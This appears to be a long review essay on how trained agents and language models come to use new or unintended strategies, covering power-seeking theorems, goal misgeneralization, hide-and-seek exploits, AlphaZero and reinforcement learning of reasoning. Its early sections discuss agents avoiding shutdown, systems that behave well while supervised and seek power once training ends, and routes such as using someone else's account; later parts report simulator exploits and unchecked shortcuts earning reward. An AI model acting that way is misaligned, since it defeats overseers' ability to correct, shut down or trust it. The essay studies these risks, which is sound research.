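Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others, A, B and C. If shutdown is worth 9, A is worth 5, B is worth 2 and C is worth 1, shutdown is best. Swapping the values of shutdown and A makes A best, and the same works for B and C. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has three counterparts that favour staying on. If all these goals are equally likely, the agent stays on three times out of four. This doesn't require any fear of being switched off, because three of the four final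 states that could have the highest value are reached by staying on.

This result assumes that the agent acts optimally, that it can observe the whole state of its environment and that the environment has the right symmetries. Trained agents are rarely optimal, and the paper leaves them to future work. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. Roughly, changing the agent's goal must be able to redirect its choice, and more of these changes must redirect it towards keeping its options open than away from that. Many decision-making methods meet this condition, including some that involve learning.

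Neither theorem gives the probability that a real agent will seek power, because developers train agents towards particular behaviour rather than choosing their goals by swapping rewards at random. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore considers only goals that fit what the agent did in training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour fitted both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. This is goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in a new situation.

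Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or do something else. It can visit the shutdown state only once but can return to some of the other states repeatedly. If it can stay in one of them from the next move onwards, and each later reward counts for 0.9 times the one before, the total is 10 times a single reward (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …). Shutdown is then the better choice only if its reward is more than ten times as large. Swapping the two rewards makes staying on better. If *n* states allow such a swap, avoiding shutdown is better under at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit the training. That is at least 80% with four such states and at least 99% with 99.

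Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal in training.
- The goal is a random draw from all those that fit its training.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- No reward is negative.
- Later rewards count for nearly as much as immediate ones.
- The agent cannot get back from the new situation to any state it met in training.

If rewards can be negative, returning to a bad state repeats the loss, so shutting down may be the better choice for many more goals. The assumption that rewards are drawn at random is harder to accept. Suppose developers had rewarded the agent a thousand times for shutting down on request. If the new states never came up in training, any assignment of rewards to them fits that training equally well. The theorem therefore still gives *n*/(*n* + 1), just as it would without the training.

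A real network uses the same weights in new situations as in old ones, so it would probably carry over some of what it learned. This might be the habit of shutting down on request, or a drive to finish the task that makes shutdown an obstacle. The theorem does not determine which, so its percentages are not forecasts for actual systems. It does show that good behaviour in training is compatible with many goals that would lead to trouble in other situations.

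*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly argues that results that rely on substantial assumptions about goals or environments give only limited support to the general thesis. It adds that instrumental convergence is more likely to predict behaviour where agents have a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. When the possible gains are smaller, the drawbacks of seeking more power could easily outweigh its usefulness for a particular goal.

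*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) hypothesises that highly capable systems with harmful goals would behave well while they expected supervisors to penalise misconduct. After noticing that training had ended, they would seek power more directly, possibly through new strategies. The theorems don't predict that the strategies would be new, since an agent can also pursue power by familiar means. An agent that needs more computing time could request it, use someone else's account or rewrite its program to need less. Instrumental convergence gives a reason to expect the agent to want the time, but doesn't predict which of these routes it would take.

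## Agents trained from scratch in simulated worlds

A network that starts with random weights and learns only in a simulator has not been trained on manuals or forum posts. Researchers have a record of its entire training and can save copies of the network throughout to see when a strategy first appears.

These agents still depend heavily on their designers, who choose the actions, the reward and the laws of physics. A simulated stick can do only what the simulator allows, but that is often more than the designers realised.

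Researchers report different kinds of surprising behavior in agents trained from scratch in simulated worlds. An agent may find a new way to reach the intended goal, use familiar methods to pursue an unintended goal, or use familiar methods to pursue the intended goal in a new setting. Studying one kind of surprise may reveal little about the others.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena. The agents could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place. According to OpenAI, which ran the experiment, the hiders received +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward. The agents received no reward for touching objects.

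Each game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 96. The table gives the approximate number of games before each new strategy appeared, with figures from Baker and colleagues and from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

| Games played | Team | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Early games | Both | Running away and chasing |
| 25 million | Hiders | Building a shelter from boxes and walls |
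| 100 million | Seekers | Pushing a ramp against the shelter and climbing in |
| 110 million | Hiders | Moving the ramps out of the way and locking them |
| 380 million | Seekers | "Surfing" on a box |
| 458 million | Hiders | Locking the boxes as well |

To surf, a seeker moved a box next to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp and stepped onto the box. It then rode the box to the shelter and looked over the wall. This worked because agents moved by applying a force to themselves, and the simulator let them do this even while standing on a box and holding it. The researchers had expected agents to build shelters but had not predicted that they would surf.

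The agents found other unintended uses of the physics. Some hiders forced ramps out of the arena by exploiting how the simulator handled contact between objects. Some seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at a certain angle. Before the researchers added a penalty for leaving the play area, a few hiders learned to take a box and run away with it indefinitely.

Each new strategy made one of the other team's strategies less useful. This fits the prediction that training favours a new strategy mainly where the old one often fails. The seekers' existing skills also mattered, since surfing combined two of them, moving boxes and climbing ramps.

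OpenAI trained other agents without competition and rewarded them for reaching situations they had rarely visited. These agents moved objects around with no obvious purpose and did not build shelters. Varied surroundings did help, since fewer of the six stages appeared when Baker and colleagues randomised the arena less during training.

The strategies were new to the agents and, in the case of surfing, to the researchers. But the agents learned them over a very large number of games; 458 million games of 240 steps each come to about 110 billion steps. There is no evidence that any seeker worked out what to do the first time it faced a locked ramp. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist quoted by Quanta Magazine, asked whether such work aims to imitate evolution, which fits an animal to one niche, or an animal's ability to solve unfamiliar problems on the spot.

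The follow-up tests suggest that these agents were closer to the first. The researchers gave the agents five new tasks and let them continue learning. Hide-and-seek training helped slightly with three. In another task, building a shelter around an object, the agents learned slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch, even though the task should have suited them. OpenAI concluded that the agents had the skill but could not use it in another context without much more training.

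### Solutions from simulated evolution

Researchers had been collecting surprises of this sort for decades from programs that imitate evolution. Such a program makes many slightly different copies of a design, tests them, and uses the best to produce the next generation, without any individual having to learn. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gathers 32 first-hand accounts of such surprises.

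In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They then disabled the gripper so it could not open or close, and expected the arm to manage only clumsy pushes. Instead, the program swept the gripper across the table and hit the box at an angle that forced the fingers apart. The fingers then closed around the box, and the arm could carry it almost as if the gripper still worked.

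Another team wanted a six-legged robot to have many ways of walking, in case it was damaged. The team's program searched for the fastest gait for each combination of how much of the time each foot touched the ground. It found a way to walk without any foot ever touching the ground, which the team had assumed was impossible. The robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

Both teams used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best solution of each kind instead of only the best overall. A slow or awkward movement can survive because it is different, and later generations can improve it. This builds exploratory diversity into the search, which probably made these solutions easier to find.

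In one case, a fault in the simulator had disabled the main motor of a robot arm, and the researchers didn't know. Evolution took five times as long as usual but still found a solution. The arm turned its elbow slowly away from the target and whipped it back, so that inertia turned the whole robot, and repeated the movement until it reached the target.

In all three cases the goal stayed the same, an obstacle blocked the usual way of reaching it, and the search found another way. We can't tell from these accounts how often this happens, because Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes and chose the best of 90 submissions. Few people would have submitted a case in which the gripper was disabled and the search found no way to use it.

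### What AlphaZero found

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. It was given only the rules and began by making random moves. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report in *AlphaZero* that it beat a world-champion program at each game. Unlike the hide-and-seek agents, AlphaZero had a built-in planner that searched possible continuations before each move.

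Its style surprised experts. In chess it would give up pieces early for an advantage that took many moves to appear. In shogi it sometimes moved its king to the middle of the board, which human players usually avoid as too dangerous.

People already knew much of what AlphaZero learned, though. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could predict many human chess concepts from its network's activity, although it was not trained on human games. In Boden's terms, these ideas were new to AlphaZero but not to history. The same study found that AlphaZero's choice of first moves narrowed during training, whereas human players' choices widened over the centuries. A finished agent may therefore show less variety than it did during training.

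In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that were new to people as well. As possible concepts, they took patterns of activity in AlphaZero's network that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from weaker ones. They kept a concept only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and it fit the patterns in AlphaZero's own games better than those in human games.

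Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts. They studied AlphaZero's choices in similar positions, and afterwards did better on positions they had not seen. Apparently, at least some of what AlphaZero had found was unfamiliar to very strong players, and they could learn it. However, all four studied AlphaZero's choices, so ordinary practice may explain part of the improvement.

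This study of AlphaZero is one of the few that compare an agent's strategies with the human record, the broadest baseline for novelty. The comparison relies on games that people played, so an idea that grandmasters know but rarely get to use could pass as new. AlphaZero was also pursuing its usual goal in its usual setting, so the study is evidence of new means that emerged from millions of practice games with the help of a planner.

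### Familiar skills and unintended goals

The standard example of goal misgeneralization is the CoinRun agent, described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it but still avoided the obstacles skilfully.

Placing the coin elsewhere in as few as 2% of the training levels made the failure much less common. The agent pursued the wrong goal using skills it already had, which its designers had expected it to use for a different purpose.

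In another of their games, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only the chests earned reward. Keys were scarce during training, so it made sense to pick up every one. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agent kept collecting keys it could never use. Collecting keys had been a means to reward but had started to work like a goal, much as Auersperg and colleagues suggested that freeing a lock might become rewarding for a cockatoo.

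More varied training makes the result harder to predict. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) wanted to predict an agent's goals from its training history. They trained agents to find a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Twelve agents had a single goal throughout, and 96 others had a second stage of training, usually with a different goal. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

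The researchers then put each of the 108 agents in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They used 276 different pairs. These tests were out-of-distribution because the agents had only seen one object at a time in training, and because some of the objects had a colour or shape that was new to them.

The agents' preferences were fairly consistent, even though no reward had ever depended on choosing between objects. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess player's rating, and used the scores to predict the results for pairs they had left out of the calculation. They correctly predicted which object was chosen more often about 90% of the time.

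Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the second goal's new features.

Brown and Young explain these results with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the values of the goal's features until their sum reaches a certain level. Suppose that level is 6, all features start at 0, and colour and shape are equally easy to learn. An agent trained on a red cross ends up with a value of 3 for red and 3 for cross.

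Now the goal changes to a black cross. The agent already values the cross at 3, so the total has to rise by only 3, split equally between the two features. Cross rises to 4.5 and black to 1.5, while red stays at 3. Given a choice between a red ring and a black ring, the agent will tend to choose the red one, even though it was trained most recently on black. If the two training stages are swapped, it will tend to choose the black one.

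The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature to affect another. Brown and Young fitted it to agents with one stage of training, and it then successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order matters but explains only a small part of the differences.

All the agents used the same kind of network and learning algorithm, so the strong influence of shape may be a quirk of that network. The researchers also trained only one agent for each training sequence without distracting objects. The result is still encouraging for prediction because a developer often knows an agent's training history before anything goes wrong. But the agents moved through the mazes much as they had before, so the study only helps predict which goal a familiar skill will serve in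 a new setting. Predicting new skills would need different tests.

### A planner that nobody built

The hide-and-seek agents had no built-in planner, but a network can learn to plan without one. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports good evidence of this in an agent that played Sokoban.

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a small warehouse. The player cannot pull, so a box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck there and the level is lost. Good play requires thinking several moves ahead. The agent learned by model-free reinforcement learning. Its network could process each position several times before moving and carry information from one move to the next.

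Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the network's internal activity. For each square, the classifiers predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions formed a map of the route the agent would take. When the researchers made the agent wait before its first move, the map became more accurate, as expected if the network was using the time to plan.

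A map could predict the agent's behaviour without influencing it, so the researchers altered the internal activity to represent a different route. The agent often took that route. This is much stronger evidence of planning than a clever solution would be, because it shows that the internal plan influenced what the agent did.

The agent faced new levels with familiar moves and a familiar goal. A plan for a new level is still a discovery within a task, because training had never rewarded that particular sequence of pushes. The network had learned to search for such sequences by training on many other levels. Nobody tested whether it could use this ability in a different game, where its internal map of box pushes would probably be of little use.

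### Is ordinary reinforcement learning enough for insight?

Epstein's pigeon experiment is a harder test, because the birds had to combine skills they had learned separately. *Reinforcement Learning and Insight in the Artificial Pigeon* (Colin and Belpaeme, 2019) recreated the experiment on a 10 × 10 grid. A simulated pigeon could walk, peck in four directions, and jump on or off a box. It learned the same skills as the real birds and then took the same test, with the banana in place of the green spot used in training.

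The researchers compared three groups of 20 agents. The first trained until they succeeded on 90% of attempts, and the second continued for another 150,000 steps. The third had no training before the test. All three groups then faced a series of test problems and kept learning.

Few of the trained agents solved the test on their first attempt, but most of Epstein's fully trained pigeons had solved it within minutes. Colin and Belpaeme concluded that standard reinforcement learning is not enough for insight. They suggested that an agent might also need to learn faster from a few examples, use multi-step routines, or try out actions in an internal model.

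Earlier training still made a large difference. The first group, which had a moderate amount of practice, learned the test quickly, while the untrained agents took far longer. The second group had practiced the same repertoire more but did worse than the first, and its agents often got stuck for a while before they suddenly improved. The extra practice had apparently made the old tasks harder to abandon, as in Duncker's experiment with the tack box.

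The comparison with real pigeons is not quite fair. Before the experiment, a pigeon has spent its life looking at objects and moving among them, while the network started with random weights and was trained only on the experiment's training tasks. Nothing in those tasks required it to treat the banana like the green spot. The algorithm also changed the network in small steps, so an agent that did not already respond correctly to the banana had little chance of adapting within a few attempts.

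Later work makes the general conclusion look too strong. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, published by DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team in 2023, describes an agent trained on an enormous variety of tasks in a simulated 3D world. When the agent met an unfamiliar task, it tried things out and used its memory of recent attempts to improve within a few tries, about as quickly as people did, without any change to its weights.

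This agent was also trained with reinforcement learning, but its tasks varied so much that no single routine would earn much reward. An agent did better if it could find out how a new task worked, so training strengthened that ability. The hide-and-seek agents had played only one game, though far more times than any person could. Colin and Belpaeme's argument therefore applies best to small networks with narrow training. The newer agent still relied on trial and error, and its success does not show that it could work out an unfamiliar solution before acting.

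## Does reinforcement learning give language models new strategies?

Unlike the simulated agents, a language model already has many skills when reinforcement learning begins. If it then solves problems it used to fail, it may have gained a new strategy, or it may be using an old one more often. Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about which of these happens, mostly based on results from mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check.

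### Base models with many attempts

A base model that fails a problem on its first attempt might solve it on its hundredth. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) therefore gave base models and versions trained with reinforcement learning up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics problems, a large base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

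In another experiment, training raised a model's first-attempt success rate from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems it could solve within 256 attempts gradually fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training helps a model find its existing solutions more efficiently but often narrows the range of problems it can solve. By contrast, a model trained by distillation, in which it learns to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger model, did better than its base model however many attempts the researchers allowed.

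Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' late successes, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems. On a set of school-level word problems, the base model gave at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 hardest problems it answered correctly. On a difficult mathematics competition, it did so for five out of six. Guessing is even less plausible in programming, where an answer has to pass a series of tests.

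Yue and colleagues also argued that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. Their evidence was that the trained model's solutions had low perplexity for the base model. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is for a model, averaged over its tokens. However, this test covered only two problems, and a solution can have low perplexity even if the base model would almost never make one of its decisive choices. If a solution has 1,000 tokens and the base model would pick one crucial token only once in 10,000 attempts, that token raises the perplexity by less than 1%.

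Counting solved problems does not show which strategies a model uses either, because two models can solve the same problem in different ways. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to the methods of the time and suggested that better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might still produce new reasoning.

### Problems beyond the base model's reach

Other researchers reached the opposite conclusion in the same year. Mingjie Liu and colleagues introduced ProRL, a method that prolongs reinforcement learning. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), ProRL extended the range of letter puzzles a model could solve, where the base model did poorly. Lifan Yuan and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine skills it already had. Abdulsalam and colleagues object that Yuan's experiment started from a large pre-trained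 model, so reinforcement learning may have amplified combinations the model had already learned from text.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found both patterns in the same models. After training on mathematics, a model usually solved more mathematics problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. On a task called BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, training raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. On one set of programming problems, the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose after training on one mix of data and fell after training on another. Large gains tend to appear where the base model starts out weak, so the dispute is partly about which problems researchers choose.

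However, a problem can become solvable without any new strategy. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, consider a solution with five steps. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, it completes all five in 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, of attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 70%, it completes all five in 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of attempts. The chance of at least one success in 128 attempts rises from about 27% to nearly 100%, although the model still follows the same steps.

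Wang and colleagues tested this idea by training models on single operations in four invented systems of algebra, then testing them on problems that required two to five operations in a row. Some problems that had been practically unsolvable became solvable, and the success rate on whole problems correlated with the product of the success rates on their steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

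Wang and colleagues call this a new capability because the model can now do something it could not do in practice before. Yue and colleagues would probably call it a more efficient use of an old one. Both descriptions fit, and which one we choose hardly matters for predicting new strategies. Researchers have to look at the steps in a strategy to find out whether it is new.

### What the rewriting model did

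Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every step that their string-rewriting model wrote, and they had generated all of its training data. For pre-training, they took random strings of 2 to 12 letters and applied 5 to 50 random steps to each. A step either expanded a letter into a longer string or contracted a string into its letter. The steps did not aim at a target string, so the model learned the legal moves without seeing a worked solution to any problem.

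In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, the model had to contract a long string to a single letter. An automatic check accepted an answer if it had the right format, each step began with the previous step's result, and the last letter was correct. It did not test whether the steps were legal, so an illegal shortcut could earn a reward if it ended on the right letter.

The problems fall into five levels, based on how the length of their ordinary step-by-step solution compares with the limit of 256 tokens. At level 1, the solution fits within the limit. Level 2 problems need one basic step more than the limit allows, level 3 problems need two more, and level 4 and 5 problems have even longer solutions. The researchers trained the model on levels 1 to 3 and tested it on all five. The table shows how many of the 16 problems at each level the model could solve before reinforcement learning.

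| Level | 64 attempts | 256 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts, even though it had never trained on those levels. Before reinforcement learning, it had failed all 16,384 attempts at each level, so its average chance of success was probably below 1 in 5,000. The comparison is a little unfair to the base model, which had learned to write random chains and had never practised aiming for a single letter. This helps explain why it could not solve every problem even at level 1. But knowing the aim would not have been enough to solve levels 4 and 5, where the ordinary solution is too long.

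The researchers sorted the trained model's contractions into four types to find out how it got around the limit. A basic contraction applies one rule of the grammar. A macro compresses a sequence of rules into one step, as when the model replaced *bae* with *a*. A parallel contraction applies separate rules at the same time, such as turning *dffae* into *bc* by contracting *dff* and *ae* together. The rest are spurious, because no combination of the rules permits them.

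At first, the model mainly got better at basic contractions. Macros began to increase after about 5,000 rounds of training and overtook basic contractions at about 12,500. Parallel contractions appeared later. The model found new macros fastest at around 10,000 rounds and kept using them, so that by the end most of the macros it wrote had already appeared at earlier checkpoints. Training had enlarged the model's repertoire, and the model could use the additions on longer problems.

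This result shows how both sides of the dispute can be partly right. The model must have first used each macro through its own sampling, so in that sense training only made existing possibilities more likely. But the base model almost never produced complete solutions to the longest problems, and training built them by combining rare steps with common ones. Whether this counts as a new strategy depends on whether "strategy" means a single macro or the whole solution.

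### Selecting shortcuts

Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained the model by rejection fine-tuning, a form of imitation. The model attempted the same kinds of problem, but they discarded its failures and trained it to reproduce its successes. At first the model improved faster this way than with reinforcement learning, but then its progress stalled and reinforcement learning pulled ahead, especially on the hardest problems.

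Reinforcement learning's advantage came from choosing among the shortcuts that the model tried, rather than from trying more of them. The imitation-trained model also tried a great many shortcuts, but most were spurious. Reinforcement learning produced fewer spurious steps and more valid macros.

The two methods treat a bad step differently when it appears in a successful attempt. Suppose the model makes four attempts at a problem and two succeed. A spurious step appears in one of the successes and in both failures. Imitation copies the successful attempt in full, including the spurious step. Reinforcement learning compares how common the step is in successes and in failures. In simplified form, the direction of the change depends on the sign of

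k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n),

where *n* of the *G* attempts succeed, and *k*⁺ and *k*⁻ are the numbers of successes and failures that contain the step. Here the result is 1/2 − 2/2 = −1/2, so training makes the step less common. A valid macro that appears in both successes and neither failure scores +1, so training makes it more common.

The formula leaves out several details of the algorithm. Abdulsalam and colleagues also show that with unlimited samples and very small updates, the two methods would push the model in the same direction. The difference arises because in real training the model learns repeatedly from small groups of attempts. This finding also qualifies the idea that more varied behaviour leads to more innovation, since variety helped much less when training did not weed out the bad steps.

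### Practice with single steps and with chains

Whether models reliably developed macros depended on the pre-training data. The researchers could give contractions extra weight when generating the random chains. If a string allowed three expansions and one contraction, for example, a weight of 1 gave the contraction a probability of 1/4, and a weight of 4 raised this to 4/7. Higher weights made contractions more common and more likely to follow one another. Models pre-trained on these chains developed macros sooner and used them more, while models pre-trained on chains generated with low contraction weights never developed macros reliably.

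The effect could have come from seeing more contractions or from seeing them in sequence. To find out which, the researchers created data with about as many contractions as a weight of 2 produced, but fewer in a row. A model trained on this data behaved much like one with a weight of 1, so exposure to single contractions was not enough and the model needed practice with chains of them.

This is one of the best-controlled results on repertoire, because the researchers varied what the model had learned before it encountered the problem and kept the later training the same. It also suggests that a list of an agent's skills is a poor guide to what it will invent, since the low-weight models had learned the same rules as the others but had less practice applying one contraction after another. Epstein's pigeons, by contrast, combined skills they had practised separately, though the banana and the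 box may have prompted each step in turn.

### Circuits in a larger model

A macro in the invented grammar is a fixed string, so the rewriting model could have memorised each one. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which Qwen3-4B, a language model already trained on ordinary text, had to simplify circuits made of logic gates such as AND and OR. They replaced the gates' names with meaningless symbols and first taught the model, from worked examples, to remove one gate at a time. They then used reinforcement learning with a limit of 128 tokens, too few to solve harder circuits one gate at a time.

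Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 39 of the 40 circuits that fitted within the limit. It could already do the task, which makes this comparison fairer than the one with the grammar. But it rarely solved the longer circuits, even with 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at the four longer levels within 16 attempts. All of these solutions used at least one valid macro.

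The researchers changed the variable names in every problem, so the model could not succeed by memorising strings. They also grouped its macros into general patterns:

| Simplification | Needed in reinforcement learning? | Applied correctly |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 circuits |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 circuits |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 circuits |
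| (X AND Y) OR X → X | No | 0 of 11 circuits |

XOR is true when exactly one of its inputs is true, so Y XOR Y is always false and Y XOR NOT Y is always true. In the first three patterns, the model can work out the bracketed part and then drop it. The model had never seen an example of the third pattern, and reinforcement learning had never required it, but it extended this method to most of the test circuits. The fourth pattern needs a different method, because the value of the bracketed part depends on X and Y.

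The result fits better with a macro that generalised to a closely related pattern than with simple recall. Qwen3-4B had probably met all four simplifications under their usual names in pre-training, so it might have recognised the disguised gates and recalled their simplifications. But recall would not readily explain why the model extended its learning to the third pattern and never applied the fourth, which is a standard textbook rule known as absorption.

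### A few decisions

Researchers can compare what a language model writes before and after training, even though most experiments lack an exact check on every step. Cheng and colleagues had a base model and its trained version each attempt 240 questions 16 times, then used a language model to group the solutions by their central idea. The average number of different ideas per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an idea that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question.

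Some of these ideas would also have turned up in another 16 attempts by the base model, so the share that training produced is smaller than 12.7%. In one programming example, all 16 base solutions compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's solutions used binary search, which repeatedly halves the search range. The base model used binary search, a standard technique, on another question, so training appears to have changed when the model chose it.

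Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, located such choices more precisely. They ran Qwen3-4B-Base and a trained version side by side on 120 competition problems. The base model wrote the solution, but wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, the researchers inserted the trained model's token. These insertions made up about 4% of the text but raised the success rate from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%.

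Part of the gain came from the first word. The trained model usually began with "Alright", and making the base model do the same raised its success rate to 13.2%. Later choices contributed more, and simple rules did not reproduce them. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but inserting "Wait" at fixed kinds of places lowered the base model's success rate to 4.5%. In a sample of successful solutions, about three quarters of the insertions were ordinary wording, such as paraphrases.

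A few insertions can still change a solution a lot, because the base model continues from each one. The hybrid's answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's. Zhang and colleagues found that with 256 attempts, the base and trained models each solved about 61% of problems, while the hybrid solved 67.5%. They don't take this as evidence of reasoning that was unavailable to the base model. Their experiment shows that training can improve decisions at a few points while the base model generates most of the solution.

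### How rare strategies get a chance

If training works by selecting from what a model tries, the model has to try a useful strategy before training can make it more common. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, suggest that training first strengthens good options that are already common, and that once these dominate, a better but rarer option can start to replace them.

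In simplified form, the expected push on an option is its probability multiplied by the difference between its success rate and the average success rate. Suppose a model picks a useless option 60% of the time, a decent one 39% and an excellent one 1%. The useless option never succeeds, the decent one succeeds 60% of the time and the excellent one always does, so the average success rate is 24.4%. The push on the decent option is 0.39 × (0.6 − 0.244), or about 0.139. The push on the excellent option is 0.01 × (1 − 0.244), or about 0.008, roughly one eighteenth as large.

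Now suppose the useless option has disappeared and the model picks the decent one 99% of the time. The average success rate is 60.4%, slightly higher than the decent option's, so the model starts to pick the decent option less often and the excellent one more often. But if the decent option had always succeeded, the excellent one would have had no advantage and would not have become more common.

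This could explain why Yue's team saw the range of solvable problems shrink while longer training in ProRL expanded it. The timing is also similar to that in the rewriting model, where macros spread only after basic steps had improved. But Yao and colleagues demonstrate the two stages most directly in a toy problem with only a few options. In a real language model, a rare strategy may become so unlikely in the first stage that it never appears in the second. Longer training therefore allows a new strategy to spread but doesn't guarantee that it will.

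Researchers can also change what the model tries. Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, had agents write a short plan before each action. They sampled the plans more randomly than the actions. During training, they showed the agents earlier plans that had failed or succeeded and asked for a different one.

In one phone task, an agent had to change a file's extension by opening a menu. With ordinary sampling, its 16 attempts tapped slightly different points on the file name, which added almost nothing to the diversity of its exploration. When the agent varied its plans, it tapped several parts of the screen, including the menu.

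In programming, the base model solved 69% of the training problems at least once in 2,048 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning and two methods that rewarded unusual or unpredictable text did not exceed this level. With varied plans, the trained agent solved an average of 73% of the problems in a single attempt. It also solved 29.2% of new problems, compared with 22.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The method also exceeded the base model's limit on household tasks in a text-based simulation.

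This is stronger evidence for the role of exploration than most of the animal studies provide, because the researchers changed how the agents explored and compared the results. But the agents could also learn from earlier failures, so variety was not the only change. The base model's limit also depends on how researchers sample it, since varying the plans helped on the programming problems even before any training. The method barely helped a model with 600 million parameters, which had almost no success with or without it, presumably because its plans were too poor to be useful.

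When a model's exploration finds no solution, a teacher can supply the missing idea. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for problems that a model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 such problems and then returned to reinforcement learning. The share of test problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the ideas came from the teacher, this is not evidence that the model invented them, but it suggests that a model may need only a little help to solve more problems.

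Partial rewards can help a model without giving it any solutions. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun and colleagues trained a small model to write programs for Manufactoria, a puzzle game in which machines sort robots by their coloured tapes. They invented a programming language for the game and wrote new puzzles, so the model could not have seen the solutions before. On one family of puzzles, it failed in all 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress because every attempt earned the same reward of zero.

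The researchers then rewarded the model for the share of tests that each program passed. This soon stopped helping, with fewer than 1% of programs fully correct. But the model now succeeded occasionally, so it had something to learn from when the researchers went back to rewarding only complete solutions. Its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more rounds, then rose abruptly, and the model eventually solved all the test puzzles in this family.

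Someone who watched only the success rate would have had little warning of this change. Researchers studying the rewriting model, by contrast, examined individual steps and could see macros spreading over thousands of rounds. Results can improve suddenly after a long period in which a strategy is rare or incomplete.

### Recombination and strategies of a new kind

The best-supported kind of novelty is combining familiar skills. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had practised with and build calculations with unfamiliar structures, though some deeply nested structures remained difficult. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that practice with two linked problems improved performance on three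 linked problems. The smallest model's success rate rose from about 40% to 69%, and the largest model's rose from 58% to 78%.

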